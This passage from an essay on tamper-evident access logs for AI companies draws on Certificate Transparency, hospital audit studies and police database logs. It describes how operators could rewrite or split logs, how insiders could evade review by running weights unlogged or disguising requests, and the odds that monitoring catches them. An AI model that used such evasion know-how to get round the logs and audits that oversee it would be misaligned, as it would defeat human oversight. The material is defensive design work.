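An operator who controls the whole log can rebuild and re-sign a tree as easily as a chain. The tree lets others detect this with little work, but only if they already hold an earlier top hash. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will ever check a particular top hash can freely alter the entries beneath it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes an evidence system for AI agents, likewise notes that people must still trust the operator when the log is kept inside the operator's own domain.

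The company has to give the top hash to someone outside it, and do so often. The simplest way is to publish it. Crosby and Wallach suggest a newspaper, because readers all see the same value and a company can't recall the copies. But if the hash is printed only once a day, a new entry can go unprotected for most of a day. An executive who used a model at 21:00 could have the entry removed before the next hash was printed, without conflicting with any published hash.

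A company can also send a hash of its log to a time-stamping service, which signs the hash together with the date and time. If the service is honest, this proves that the log existed in that form by then, but not that it was the only version. A company could have two logs stamped every night and later produce whichever suited it. This is a form of *split view*, which Certificate Transparency uses outside witnesses to counter. To prevent it, an auditor needs to receive every hash as it is made.

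A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single company can rewrite it. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare recording the hash on a blockchain with keeping it in-house, signing it, using a transparency log and using a time-stamping service. They argue that only the blockchain lets two parties settle a dispute if they never agreed in advance on whom to trust. They measured the work involved on a test network and estimated that recording one hash for every 100 events would cost $6,885 per 100,000 events on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. At one event a second, up to 100 seconds of activity would be open to tampering before the next hash was recorded.

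Even at $2.30, a blockchain seems unnecessary for most of the cases here. An AI company can agree in advance with its regulator or board on where to put the hashes, and Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a time-stamping service or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler in that case. The blockchain also holds only the hash, so if the company loses or withholds the log, others can tell that it existed but not what it contained.

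Schneier and Kelsey suggest another option, in which machines enter their latest hashes in one another's logs. Two rival AI developers could do this every few minutes without showing each other any log entries. Either company would then need the other's help to rewrite its log's history undetected.

### What it costs

Crosby and Wallach tested their tree on four million events from 13 university servers, replayed 20 times to make 80 million. On one core of an ordinary processor of the time, the prototype added 1,750 events a second. Signing the top hash after each event took 83% of the processing time, and moving the signing to other processors raised the rate to 10,500 events a second. Both rates far exceed the roughly ten events a second that the servers had produced in total.

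Newer software for recording AI agents is also fast. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports about 44,600 chained events a second on a single core, or about 22 microseconds each. That is 93 times as long as adding an item to a plain list in memory, but still very short. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of about 48 microseconds for their full system, compared with 20 for plain logging, mostly on artificial workloads. The slowest 1% of events took around 30 milliseconds because the system was preparing a hash for the blockchain, which it could do in the background. A model call typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so users would be unlikely to notice the delay from logging.

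Heavy load causes more trouble than the cryptographic calculations. Zhao and colleagues stress-tested systems that record the requests programs make to the operating system, which can arrive in enormous numbers. They repeated each experiment 30 times on a virtual machine with 36 processor cores. Nitro lost almost no records, while the other systems lost between 31% and 98%. QuickLog2, the best earlier tamper-evident design they tried, lost more than 90% in most tests and often crashed.

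Nitro's developers ran that comparison themselves, and an access log would normally handle far fewer events. But a much smaller system can lose records too. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) found that a ledger of agents' actions lost 9.66% of its records with two programs writing at once and 31.32% with eight. A lock that made the programs take turns eliminated the loss but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. A company that relied on such a ledger without testing it might blame an insider for gaps its own software had caused, or overlook an insider's deletions because gaps were normal.

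### False entries and missing ones

All these designs protect an entry only after someone has written it. Schneier and Kelsey note that a machine under an attacker's control will log whatever the attacker wants, and Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a dishonest user could submit garbage. If the test engineer lies about her purpose, an inclusion proof years later will show that she made the declaration but not that it was false, though proof that she made it may help to convict her.

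Cryptography can't stop someone from deleting the log, although an outside copy of the top hash will show that the log existed. Protecting against deletion requires storage that physically allows data to be written only once, or a copy of the log held by someone else.

Unrecorded uses are even harder to detect. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly do not aim for completeness, because a recorder cannot capture actions that bypass it. Sequence numbers do not help, since an event gets a number only when the log receives it. If a researcher ran the weights with her own script, her company's log would still pass every inclusion and consistency check.

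## Certificate Transparency: a public log that its operators cannot quietly rewrite

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs, each a Merkle tree, that record the certificates websites use to prove who they are. Its designers had to get the top hashes to outsiders and make sure every entry reached the log, and an AI company with an access log would face the same two problems. ctlogs.dev's *Certificate Transparency Search*, a commercial search service, counts 30.1 billion certificates across 84 active logs and 115 older ones.

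### Web certificates and the DigiNotar breach

When someone visits her bank's website, her browser needs to know that the computer at the other end belongs to the bank. The bank's server presents a certificate, a file containing the site's name and a public key, signed by a company called a certificate authority. Before signing, the authority should check that whoever wants the certificate controls the name. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of trusted authorities and accept a certificate if its chain of signatures leads back to an authority on that list.

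Almost any authority on the list can sign for almost any site, as ITLDC's *When a Certificate Authority Loses Public Trust* explains. A bank that chooses a careful authority is therefore still at risk if another authority is careless.

In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued his first false certificate on 10 July. Investigators eventually counted 531, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*. Someone used one of them to impersonate Google to users at 298,140 internet addresses. An interim report had already traced more than 99% of the affected addresses to Iran. Most browsers accepted the certificate because its signature was genuine. Chrome showed a warning because Google had built into it a short list of the authorities that could vouch for Google's own sites. The attack came to light in August, when a Chrome user in Iran reported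 the warning. DigiNotar did not promptly tell its customers or the government, as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, complained in *Operation Black Tulip*. The company went bankrupt that September.

DigiNotar kept its logs on its own servers. DShield's *DigiNotar audit*, a summary of the interim report, notes that parts of the logs on some servers had disappeared, so the company did not know which certificates it had issued. It could not give browser makers a complete list of certificates to block, and the Dutch government withdrew trust from all of DigiNotar's certificates, including the legitimate ones.

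### One certificate's path through the system

The remedy was a system of public logs, described in *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the second version of the technical standard. Anyone can read the logs to see which certificates an authority has issued. The standard's stated aim is for browsers and other software to eventually refuse any certificate that is not in a log, which would force authorities to log every certificate they issue.

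Suppose a bank wants a new certificate. The authority checks that the bank controls the name, prepares a preliminary version of the certificate and submits it to several logs. Each log operator replies with a *signed certificate timestamp*, a signed promise to add the certificate to the tree within a fixed period, the *maximum merge delay*. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) gives the usual period as 24 hours. The operator sends a promise because rebuilding the tree takes time and the authority does not want to keep its customer waiting. The authority copies the promises into the final certificate, and the bank installs it.

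A visitor's browser then checks the authority's signature and the promises. Firefox requires two promises from different log operators if the certificate is valid for 180 days or less, and three if it is valid for longer (Wilson, 2025, *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*). If the promises are missing, the browser refuses to connect normally. A thief who has stolen an authority's key therefore has to publish the forged certificate, where the bank can find it, or get two log operators to sign promises they don't intend to keep.

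Anyone who has seen a promise can later ask the log operator for an inclusion proof. If the operator can't supply one, the signed promise is evidence against them, according to a draft of the standard, IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021). Google also runs a program that checks whether logs are available, include the certificates they should and stay consistent (Acer, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*, 2025).

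Somebody still has to read the entries, so services called *monitors* copy every log and search it for particular names. One monitoring company, SSLMate, keeps a 51-terabyte database for this, according to its owner's blog, agwa.name. When a certificate for a customer's site appears, the manager of the site gets an alert and checks whether she asked for it. A forger can still use the certificate in the meantime.

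### Split views and witnesses

A monitor sees only what the log operator sends. In the eight-session tree from the previous section, the genuine top hash was 656, and editing one entry changed it to 268. A dishonest operator could keep both trees, send 656 to an auditor and 268 to a regulator, and give each valid consistency proofs as the log grew. On the web, the operator could show a victim's browser a tree containing the forged certificate and show every monitor a tree without it.

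The standard acknowledges this gap. It says that people have to treat each log as a trusted third party, because an operator can get around the checks by showing different versions of the log to different people.

If the auditor and the regulator compare the top hashes they hold for eight entries, they will see that the two differ. The operator signed both hashes, so he can't claim that somebody else made one of them. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* requires logs to be "consistent from every point of view", and Google tests them before Chrome accepts them. An operator might recognise Google's test program and send it the clean version, which is one reason for Chrome to check promises that ordinary users' browsers have come across. Hardenize, a security company, describes this practice as verifying certificates actually observed in public.

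Comparing top hashes works only if the right people get in touch with each other, and witnesses remove that need. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last top hash it signed and signs a new one only after receiving a consistency proof from the old one. A witness that has signed the top hash 656 will refuse to sign 268 or any later top hash that builds on 268. Readers reject any top hash without enough witness signatures.

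Suppose there are five witnesses and a top hash needs four signatures. Two versions of the log would need eight signatures between them, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. In general, if k of n witnesses must sign, a split view requires at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses. Requiring all five signatures would be stricter, but then one broken server could halt the log.

Browsers do not currently require witness signatures. Their rules count promises from log operators, so the web's defence against split views is mostly to compare the versions of a log that different parties see. An attacker would also have to corrupt more than one operator.

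### What people found in the logs

In September 2015 Google noticed in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it while testing its own systems, and Google might never have learned of it without the logs. Symantec's first count of such test certificates was far too low, and after further problems Chrome stopped trusting its certificates altogether in 2018.

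The response to a more recent attack went about as well as one could hope. In September 2026 attackers hijacked the registries that run the national web endings of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa. They changed the records of who controls each name, then asked for certificates in the ordinary way. Akamai's *When DNS Trust Breaks* reports that they obtained at least 12 for Google and YouTube names, that these appeared in the logs between 22 and 27 September, and that the certificate authorities had revoked all of them by 1 October. Google searched the logs and found other victims, including several large brands (CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* puts the total at 32 certificates). But Google said it could not guarantee that it had found every affected name, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack three country-code domain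 registries, obtain HTTPS certificates for Google domains* (2026).

The authorities in that case apparently did nothing wrong. They checked who controlled the domain names, and the attackers controlled them at the time. The log accurately recorded certificates obtained by fraud, much as an access log would accurately record a session that a thief opened with an engineer's password.

Unauthorized certificates can go unnoticed in a public log if nobody checks it. This happened with certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare DNS service that millions of devices use to find websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for the address without permission and submitted them to the public logs, where anyone could have seen them. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1*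 (2025) dates the first certificate to 18 February 2024 and the first public report to 1 September 2025, more than 18 months later.

Cloudflare runs logs itself and sells customers a service that watches them, so it was better placed than almost anyone to notice the certificates. It admits that its alert system did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, that its filters could not adequately separate suspicious certificates from the many legitimate ones, and that it had not switched on alerts for all its domain names because they were so noisy. When outsiders reported the certificates through its official channel on 2 and 3 September, staff misjudged both reports. The company reacted only after Zhang wrote to a public mailing list (*Incident Report*, 2025), when three of the certificates were still valid.

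Once they had a reason to search the record, other readers of the list went through Fina's entries. Within two days they had found a certificate for an address assigned to Oracle, along with certificates for internal addresses and malformed names.

Fina said the certificates were for internal testing and that it had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare found no sign of misuse, but it could not verify what Fina said about the keys. The danger was limited because Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple devices did not trust Fina by default, although Microsoft did. Cloudflare calls the detection lucky because most software that uses the 1.1.1.1 service doesn't check for logging, so Fina could have skipped the logs and the certificates would still have worked.

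### Why an absence from the log can be evidence

In October 2026 a researcher discovered that eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, had created eight intermediate certificates with very weak keys. An authority uses intermediate certificates to sign other people's certificates. Their private keys should be random numbers more than 100 digits long, but all eight were below 256, and one was 4. In *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, Helme (2026) reports recovering all eight on a laptop in under a second. For about 17 months, anyone who looked could have forged certificates for any site.

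Nobody can know how many people had worked out the keys. But six of the eight were for websites, and no website certificate signed with them had ever appeared in the logs. Chrome refuses unlogged certificates, so this is good evidence that nobody used a forged one against Chrome users under the browser's normal settings.

The same evidence does not cover other software. According to Helme, curl, Python, Java, git and most other programs that make secure connections do not check by default whether a certificate has been logged, so a forger could have attacked them without leaving an entry in the log.

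Browser makers could also punish the authority. According to Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026), Mozilla withdrew trust from the root certificate at the top of eMudhra's chain within three days of the discovery, and Google announced that Chrome would do the same. The article also reports eMudhra's estimate that about 30,000 customer certificates would need replacing.

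### Logs that failed, and the newer design

Log operators break their promises too, usually by accident. Aas, who works for Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates and runs logs, reports several incidents in which important logs missed the 24-hour deadline. Browser makers can stop trusting a log that misses it.

In 2021 a single flipped bit corrupted Yeti 2022, a log run by DigiCert. The entries no longer produced the top hash that DigiCert had signed, and DigiCert could not correct the tree without contradicting its own signature, so it closed the log to new certificates. An AI company should expect the same problem with its access log. A small hardware fault could look exactly like tampering, and the company could never repair it, which is a good reason to write every entry to two logs.

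The old design was also expensive. Let's Encrypt was paying nearly a million dollars a year in cloud costs for its logs. Each log held 7 to 10 terabytes in a database, and readers who tried to download everything sometimes overloaded the logs. In the newer *static* design, the operator publishes the tree as plain files of 256 entries or hashes each, which ordinary web storage can deliver cheaply. The operator also normally adds a certificate to the tree before signing the promise, so there is hardly any delay to exploit. Chrome allows static logs a merge delay of at most one minute.

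Chrome began accepting promises from static logs in March 2025, as long as each certificate also had one from an older log (DeBlasio, 2025, *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*). In November Google proposed dropping that condition. Let's Encrypt stopped writing to its old logs that month and planned to shut them down at the end of February 2026.

The logging rules also became stricter. Until 2026, an authority could leave a certificate out of the logs if the customer accepted that browsers would show a warning. A new requirement removed that option, so DigiCert announced that it would log all new public certificates from 1 June 2026. The Hacker News reported in March 2026 that Google was also developing Merkle Tree Certificates. In that design, each certificate contains a proof of its own place in a tree, so an authority cannot issue a valid one without first adding it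 to the tree.

### How far the comparison with model access holds

A certificate is public because a website shows it to every visitor. Some of DigiCert's customers had still asked to keep theirs out of the logs, for instance because a domain name would reveal a brand or the layout of a private network. An access log is far more sensitive, because it would show which unreleased models exist, who tests them and what for. Nobody is likely to publish such entries, but that isn't necessary, since the top hash can be public while the entries stay private.

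Enforcement is a much bigger difference. Certificate Transparency gets close to a complete record because the major browsers reject unlogged certificates, whereas a model's answer is just as useful whether or not it is logged. If an executive asks an unreleased model how to pressure a board member, he can read the reply and act on it without it passing through any software outside the company that could reject it.

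Some outputs can be checked before anyone uses them. A company could set its code repository to reject model-written code unless it comes with proof that the session is in the log. A regulator could ignore safety test results that lack such proof. These checks would cover a fair amount of ordinary research but would miss advice, plans and stolen information, which are probably the outputs that matter most in the hands of a corrupt executive. OpenAI's Control Room similarly refuses jobs without an ID, but OpenAI runs it and could change the rule.

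The signed promise is also somewhat less effective for logging AI use. A website has to give its promises to every visitor, so other people hold the evidence. An employee who got a signed receipt for each session could delete it. Receipts might still protect an honest engineer, who could prove that her boss approved a session that the company later denied.

An access log also has no obvious person to check it. A site owner can search certificate logs for her site's name, and she has reason to, because she loses customers or data if someone impersonates her. An access log names the person who used the model, not the person harmed. If an executive had a model plan a campaign against a journalist, the journalist's name would appear only in the transcript, and the log would contain only a hash of that. She would have no reason to search the log, and a search for her name would find nothing. Cloudflare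 had a reason to search, knew what to search for and had the tools, but it still missed 12 certificates, so a company should not expect much from a log that relies on volunteers. It would have to pay reviewers and keep false alarms rare enough that they continue to read the alerts.

### What an AI company could copy

A company could keep its access log as a Merkle tree and send a signed top hash every minute to five outside witnesses, for example a regulator, an audit firm, a university, a rival developer and a committee of the board. Each witness would receive only the hash and the number of entries, and no other information about any session. If four of the five had to sign each hash, the company could not show its board one history and a court another unless at least three witnesses signed both.

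The witnesses would have to be independent in practice. Google makes log operators declare that they are organisationally separate from one another and report any change. An AI company's witnesses would need a similar rule that also covers financial ties, because an investor, a major supplier and an auditor who fears losing the contract could all have reasons to please the chief executive. A board committee is the weakest of the five if the chief executive helped choose its members.

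This arrangement would let outsiders see that the log has stopped, which the earlier argument about the off switch called for. If the company switched the log off, the witnesses would notice within minutes. But they would not notice if the company kept it running and exempted one person, because everyone else's sessions would keep the hashes coming on schedule. To prevent that, the machines that run the model would have to refuse to work without a record, as browsers refuse certificates that haven't been logged.

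## Hospital records: whether access audits stop staff from looking

Hospital record systems allow access in doubtful cases, unlike the systems that run railway signals and nuclear plants, because a doctor who can't open a file may harm the patient, as Hystad (2014) notes in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis. Care is also hard to predict, so clinicians need a way around the rules in an emergency, according to the doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009). Many hospitals therefore give staff wide access, log what they open and look for misuse afterwards. An AI company takes the same risk if it lets its researchers use powerful models freely and relies on the log to expose the few who abuse them.

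### A nurse who could not prove who had looked

In *I v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights heard a complaint from a nurse with HIV. She worked in the eye clinic of a public hospital and was a patient of its infectious diseases clinic. Early in 1992, when all hospital staff could read the patient register, she began to suspect that her colleagues knew about her illness. She told her doctor about this that summer, and the hospital then let only the clinic treating her read her file and registered her under a false name.

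In November 1996 she asked the county authorities to find out who had opened her file. The hospital couldn't tell them because its system kept only the five most recent consultations, recorded the working unit instead of the person, and deleted these records once the file went back to the archives. She sued. The Finnish appeal court believed her account of colleagues' hints and remarks, but found no firm evidence that anyone had read the file unlawfully, and ordered her to pay the other side's legal costs.

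The European court ruled unanimously that Finland had failed to protect her private life, although nobody had proved that a colleague had looked at her file. The judges thought that asking her to prove this overlooked the hospital's poor record-keeping. A log of everyone who had opened the file, or tighter limits on who could open it, would have put her in a better position. The court awarded her €8,000 for distress and about €25,800 for legal costs.

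Under the judgment, a log is not enough by itself. The judges put most weight on the hospital's breach of a Finnish law that already required it to secure such files, and they wanted protection that kept unauthorised readers out "in the first place". The nurse made her request more than four years after she first became suspicious, so even a complete log would have been useless to her if the hospital had deleted entries after a year. The hospital started recording each reader by name in March 1998.

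### The email trial

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports the best test of whether auditing stops staff from looking at records they shouldn't, a trial at a large academic medical centre. Between January and July 2018, the centre's monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had opened, without permission, the record of a patient they were not treating. The centre picked 219 of them at random and emailed each one on the night of the access. The email said that the employee had opened a record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The other 225 were not contacted. The centre later confirmed that every case was a real breach, and it disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

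Only 4 of the warned employees (2%) improperly accessed records again before the end of July, compared with 90 of the unwarned ones (40%). Those 90 people made 326 further improper accesses, 88 of them within ten days of the first.

This is a very large effect for one email. But the trial covered only people the system had already caught, so it measured whether a warning prevents a second offence, not whether logging deters a first. All 444 had looked at records while the hospital was monitoring them. The centre also used the same system to count repeat offences. After the email, an employee could have kept looking under a colleague's login, and the trial would have counted him as having stopped.

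In 313 of the 326 repeat offences, the employee went back to the same patient's record. Perhaps many of these employees were following a relative's or colleague's illness, and an email about that one file was enough to stop them. An insider who is using an AI model to steal its weights has more at stake than a curious employee, and an email might only make him more careful.

The write-up has some faults. Its title calls the trial nonrandomized, but the text describes random selection, and MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, a copy of the registry entry, calls it randomized. The paragraph on statistics describes a comparison of hospitals' Medicaid costs, presumably included by mistake from another paper. The registry lists Protenus, a company that sells monitoring software to hospitals, as lead sponsor. Culbertson co-founded Protenus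 and was its chief executive, and the company promotes the result as "95% effective" in Protenus' *JAMA Open Network Article*. It's hard to see how any of this could produce a gap as large as 2% versus 40% between equal groups, but a repeat at another hospital, run by people with no commercial interest in the result, would be very useful.

Survey evidence on deterrence is weaker. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* surveyed staff at one Taiwanese medical centre about whether they intended to comply with the policy. The more closely they felt monitored, the less the certainty of punishment affected that intention. Perhaps people who already feel watched don't need the threat as well. But the study used a convenience sample, and people don't always follow rules they intend to follow.

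The results from the unwarned group may be more useful to an AI company than those from the warned group. The system recorded and flagged every unwarned employee, yet 40% of them kept looking at records. A company that logs its staff but never responds to the alerts should probably expect a similar result.

### When exceptions become routine

Many hospitals also ask for a reason when staff open a file outside the normal rules. Norwegian hospitals limit access by role and let staff override the limits in two ways. With the *emergency override*, often called "break the glass", the user typically has to give a reason and retype a password, and can see only part of the record for a limited time. Under Norwegian guidelines, hospitals should follow up each use as a deviation. The *general exception* is for legitimate needs not foreseen in the access rules, and the user normally picks a reason from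 a list.

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital system in which staff routinely used exceptions to the access rules. Auditing the logs for misuse was not feasible because they were so large and so many of the reasons recorded for exceptions were standard or uninformative. The informative reasons did suggest how the hospital could change its rules so that staff would need fewer exceptions.

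Rostad later counted a month of overrides at eight hospitals in central Norway. According to Hystad, staff used the emergency override 67 times and the general exception 54,096 times, with the general exception accounting for 17% of all record views. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, the general exception accounted for about 15% of the documents that staff opened. A third of those who used it most did not deliberately choose a reason from the list. Of 17 frequent users whom researchers interviewed, about half called the exception irritating and the other half said you get used to it.

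The retyped password and the follow-up may have helped keep the number of emergency accesses down to 67, but real emergencies are also rarer than gaps in the rules, and the general exception gave staff an easier way in. If the hospitals had abolished that exception, staff would presumably have used emergency access for many of the 54,096 cases.

An AI company would also be tempted to add a field where staff enter a reason for access, and to assume this solves the problem. If a sixth of its sessions with unreleased models used an exception to the access rules, reviewers could learn very little from seeing that a particular session had used one. The company would do better to treat that share as a measure of how badly its access rules fit the work.

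### Software that looks for the reason itself

A hospital can have software search its other data for the reasons staff opened records, instead of asking them. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) defines an explanation as a path through the database from the patient to the employee who opened the record. If a patient, Alice, had an appointment with Dr Dave, the path runs from Alice to the appointment to Dr Dave, which explains why he opened her record.

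Nurse Nick works with Dr Dave but has no appointment with Alice, and the database may not record who works with whom, so the software infers this from the log. When two employees have opened the same patient's record, that record adds 1/n² to the strength of their link, where n is the number of people who opened it. A record that half the hospital has opened therefore adds almost nothing. If two nurses have both opened one record that three people opened in total and another that only they opened, the strength of their link is 1/9 + 1/4, or about 0.36. A clustering program then divides the staff into groups with strong links. One group clearly matched the hospital's cancer centre, and another combined psychiatric staff with the medical students training there that week.

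Fabbri and LeFevre tried this on a week of data from the University of Michigan Health System, in which 12,000 employees made about 4.5 million accesses to the records of 124,000 patients. They built the groups from the first six days and tested them on the seventh. The software found an explanation for over 94% of that day's accesses.

That figure includes every repeat access, because the software counts an access as explained if the same person had opened the record before. Repeats made up most of the log. Appointments, visits and documents that named the employee explained only about 11% of first accesses. Adding laboratory, medication and radiology records and the inferred groups raised this to 73%.

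The gain came with more false explanations. To measure these, Fabbri and LeFevre added an equal number of fake accesses that paired employees with patients at random. When the software used the additional records and the broadest inferred groups, only 66% of the accesses it explained were real.

The repeat rule looks especially risky given the email trial, in which 96% of the repeat offences were returns to the same patient. Software with this rule would have accepted all of those returns, so a hospital that missed the first access would never have seen the later ones on its list. The obvious fix is to accept a repeat only if the first access had a reason of its own.

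The remaining six percent of 4.5 million weekly accesses is still 270,000 a week. In a later paper, *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (2013), Fabbri and LeFevre added patients' diagnoses so that compliance officers would have fewer cases to read. By 2017 there was a company, Maize Analytics, and the developer's own sales claim that the method filtered out 95–99% of accesses appears on a slide in Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017). Even at 99%, a hospital of Michigan's size would have 45,000 accesses left over each week.

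A pilot in Oslo searched for suspicious patterns instead and produced a far shorter list. Hystad reports that the program scored about 7.3 million lookups and gave 150 an especially high score, and that clinic heads followed up 29. Any hospital could handle 150 cases, but the list may be short because the program missed most of the misuse. Nobody can tell without knowing which of the other lookups were improper.

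AI companies keep records comparable to a hospital's appointment book, such as test plans, job tickets and team lists. A program could check whether the test engineer's run 12 appears in a plan assigned to her team, and send reviewers only the sessions with no such link. This would work much less well for a chief executive, whose job involves nearly everything the company does. It could also fail to catch a group misusing a model together, because the software would treat their shared projects as a reason for the use.

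### The odds of detection

Suppose a company reviews a random 5% of sessions. A single improper session then has a 95% chance of escaping review, and 20 improper sessions all escape with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance that reviewers see at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Reviewers won't recognise every improper session they see. If they recognise half, the chance of detecting each improper session falls to 2.5%, and the chance of detecting at least one over 20 such sessions falls to 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The table gives the chance of at least one detection at other review rates, still assuming reviewers recognise half.

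| Improper sessions | 1% reviewed | 5% reviewed | 20% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 12% | 41% |
| 20 | 10% | 40% | 88% |
| 100 | 39% | 92% | over 99% |

The 1% column may be the realistic one for hospitals. Imprivata (2015) argued that most health systems effectively covered less than 1% of accesses, though it sells monitoring tools and so has an interest in the answer.

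These numbers are too optimistic in one respect, because they treat each review as an independent chance of detection. An executive who words every request as ordinary strategy work may fool reviewers every time. If half of all insiders can do this indefinitely and reviewers recognise the other half the first time they review a session, the chance of detection over 20 sessions is 32%, and more sessions cannot raise it above 50%.

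Whether these odds of detection deter an insider depends on what they stand to gain and lose. An insider who weighs the two rationally will hold back if the chance of detection times the penalty is larger than the gain. At a 40% chance, the penalty has to be more than two and a half times the gain. For someone who needs only one session, the chance is 2.5%, so the penalty has to be more than 40 times the gain. Losing a job is not that large a penalty when the gain is a copy of the model's weights. If nobody can punish the insider, the review rate makes no difference. People also act on the odds they perceive, so the email may have worked so well because it told employees that the hospital had already noticed them.

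Random sampling is a poor use of reviewers. At Michigan, 5% of a week's accesses would have been 225,000 records. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 7,500 hours, or full-time work for nearly 190 people. The explanation software left about as many accesses to review, but these would include every improper access for which it found no reason, while a random 5% sample would include only about one in twenty of them. An AI company could review every session in which someone uses a helpful-only model, as long as there are few enough. If reviewers recognise half of the improper sessions they read, a single improper session would have a 50% chance of being detected.

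More scrutiny can also deter people who should look. In one Norwegian survey that Hystad cites, 5.1% of respondents had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the log would show they had opened it. In another, 14.7% agreed at least partly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they needed for their work. The AI equivalent would be a safety tester who skips the most alarming test because of how it would look in the record. A company could reduce this risk by approving such tests in advance and recording the reasons in the log.

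### Letting patients see who looked

Some countries, including Estonia and Norway, let people see who has opened their health records. Norway's national health portal shows the date, the reader's name, the event, the type of data and the reason, according to Helsenorge's *How health data about you is shared*. Patients can also see a list of hospital employees who have opened their records (Helsenorge, *Patient records*).

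A patient may know things that no auditor knows, such as that a name on the list belongs to her former husband's sister. The Finnish nurse would have recognised her colleagues' names immediately. But patients often can't interpret what they see. Fabbri and LeFevre designed their explanations partly for people who know their own doctor but not the radiologist who read their X-ray. *Understanding Patients' Experiences of Digital Ethics in a Digitalised Healthcare System* quotes a patient who noticed that a health worker other than their dietitian had opened old reports, could not understand why, and felt uncomfortable. Another wanted patients to be able to see who had viewed what, and when.

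Interviews like these can show what patients want, but not whether staff snoop less once patients can check on them. Norway's health regions opened their records to patients at different times, so researchers could compare how often staff made unexplained lookups before and after each change.

An AI company's access log doesn't name the people harmed, but the company could show each employee the sessions recorded under her name, and each authoriser the sessions recorded as approved by him. If a test engineer saw a session at three in the morning, when she wasn't working, she would know at once that either somebody had her password or one of her agents had kept running without her.

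## Police and FBI databases: what a declared purpose is worth

Users of police and intelligence databases often have to say why they are searching, much as the test engineer had to declare a purpose in the sample entry. Having to give a reason might make someone reconsider, and it gives a reviewer something to check. But users might also enter meaningless reasons, as staff often did in the Norwegian hospitals where they picked reasons from a list.

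### Officers who looked up people they knew

In 2016 the Associated Press reported that US police officers had used criminal-history and driver databases for private ends. They had looked up former partners, neighbours, celebrities and journalists, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. The reporters analysed records from all 50 states and about three dozen of the largest cities. They found more than 325 cases between 2013 and 2015 in which officers or other employees were fired, were suspended or resigned over such misuse. More than 250 other cases ended in a reprimand, counselling or another light penalty, and the penalty was unclear in 90 more, according to Computerworld.

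That makes roughly 665 cases in three years for the whole country. The medical centre in the email trial flagged 444 employees in about seven months because it used software to find them. Unless police officers are far less prone to snooping than hospital staff, the national figure mostly measures how often departments caught someone. The Associated Press itself warned that no agency counts these cases nationally and that many are missing because records are patchy.

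Requiring a stated purpose does little to stop this kind of misuse. To search criminal histories in the FBI's national system, an officer must enter a one-letter purpose code. If he is checking on his ex-wife, he can enter C, for criminal justice, the same code officers use for legitimate searches. She may find out if he reveals what he learned, for example by turning up at an address she never gave him, but a neighbour whose record he read out of curiosity will probably never know.

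### Reasons in the licence-plate logs

Flock Safety supplies police with roadside cameras that record the plate, make and model of every passing car. Its network links thousands of these systems, so an officer in one state can search cameras in many others. Techdirt reports that the software prompts the officer for a reason, a case number or both. The reasons go into audit logs, which journalists and campaigners have obtained through public records requests. EFF collected records of more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies made between December 2024 and October 2025.

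Many of the reasons were candid. More than 50 agencies ran searches related to protests, according to The Record's *Flock Safety cameras used to monitor protesters, rights group finds*. Police in Tulsa logged at least 38. EFF found that Delaware State Police searched nine times in one month in connection with an animal-rights group. Over 80 agencies used terms that stereotype Romani people, often without mentioning any crime. Reporters also found thousands of searches tagged with words such as "ICE" or "deportee".

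Some of the protest searches may have concerned a real crime, and the officers may have thought all of them proper. But having to type a reason evidently did not deter them. In one case, officers in Texas wrote that the woman they were looking for had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but records released later showed that his deputies had also opened an investigation into the death of the fetus. The logged reason was therefore a better guide to what the deputies were investigating than the explanation the sheriff gave afterwards.

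Other officers gave almost no reason for their searches. The ACLU of Oregon, a civil-liberties group, complains that no mechanism ensures the reasons are accurate, and that many are as vague as "investigation" or "crime". It cites an EFF analysis that found reasons this vague in more than 14% of 11.4 million searches. *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, from Have I Been Flocked, a site that campaigns against the company, gives "inv" and "sus" as examples. It estimates that a small Virginia town that promises to review the nationwide searches of its cameras would have to review about 150,000 a week. At two minutes each, that would take 125 people working full-time.

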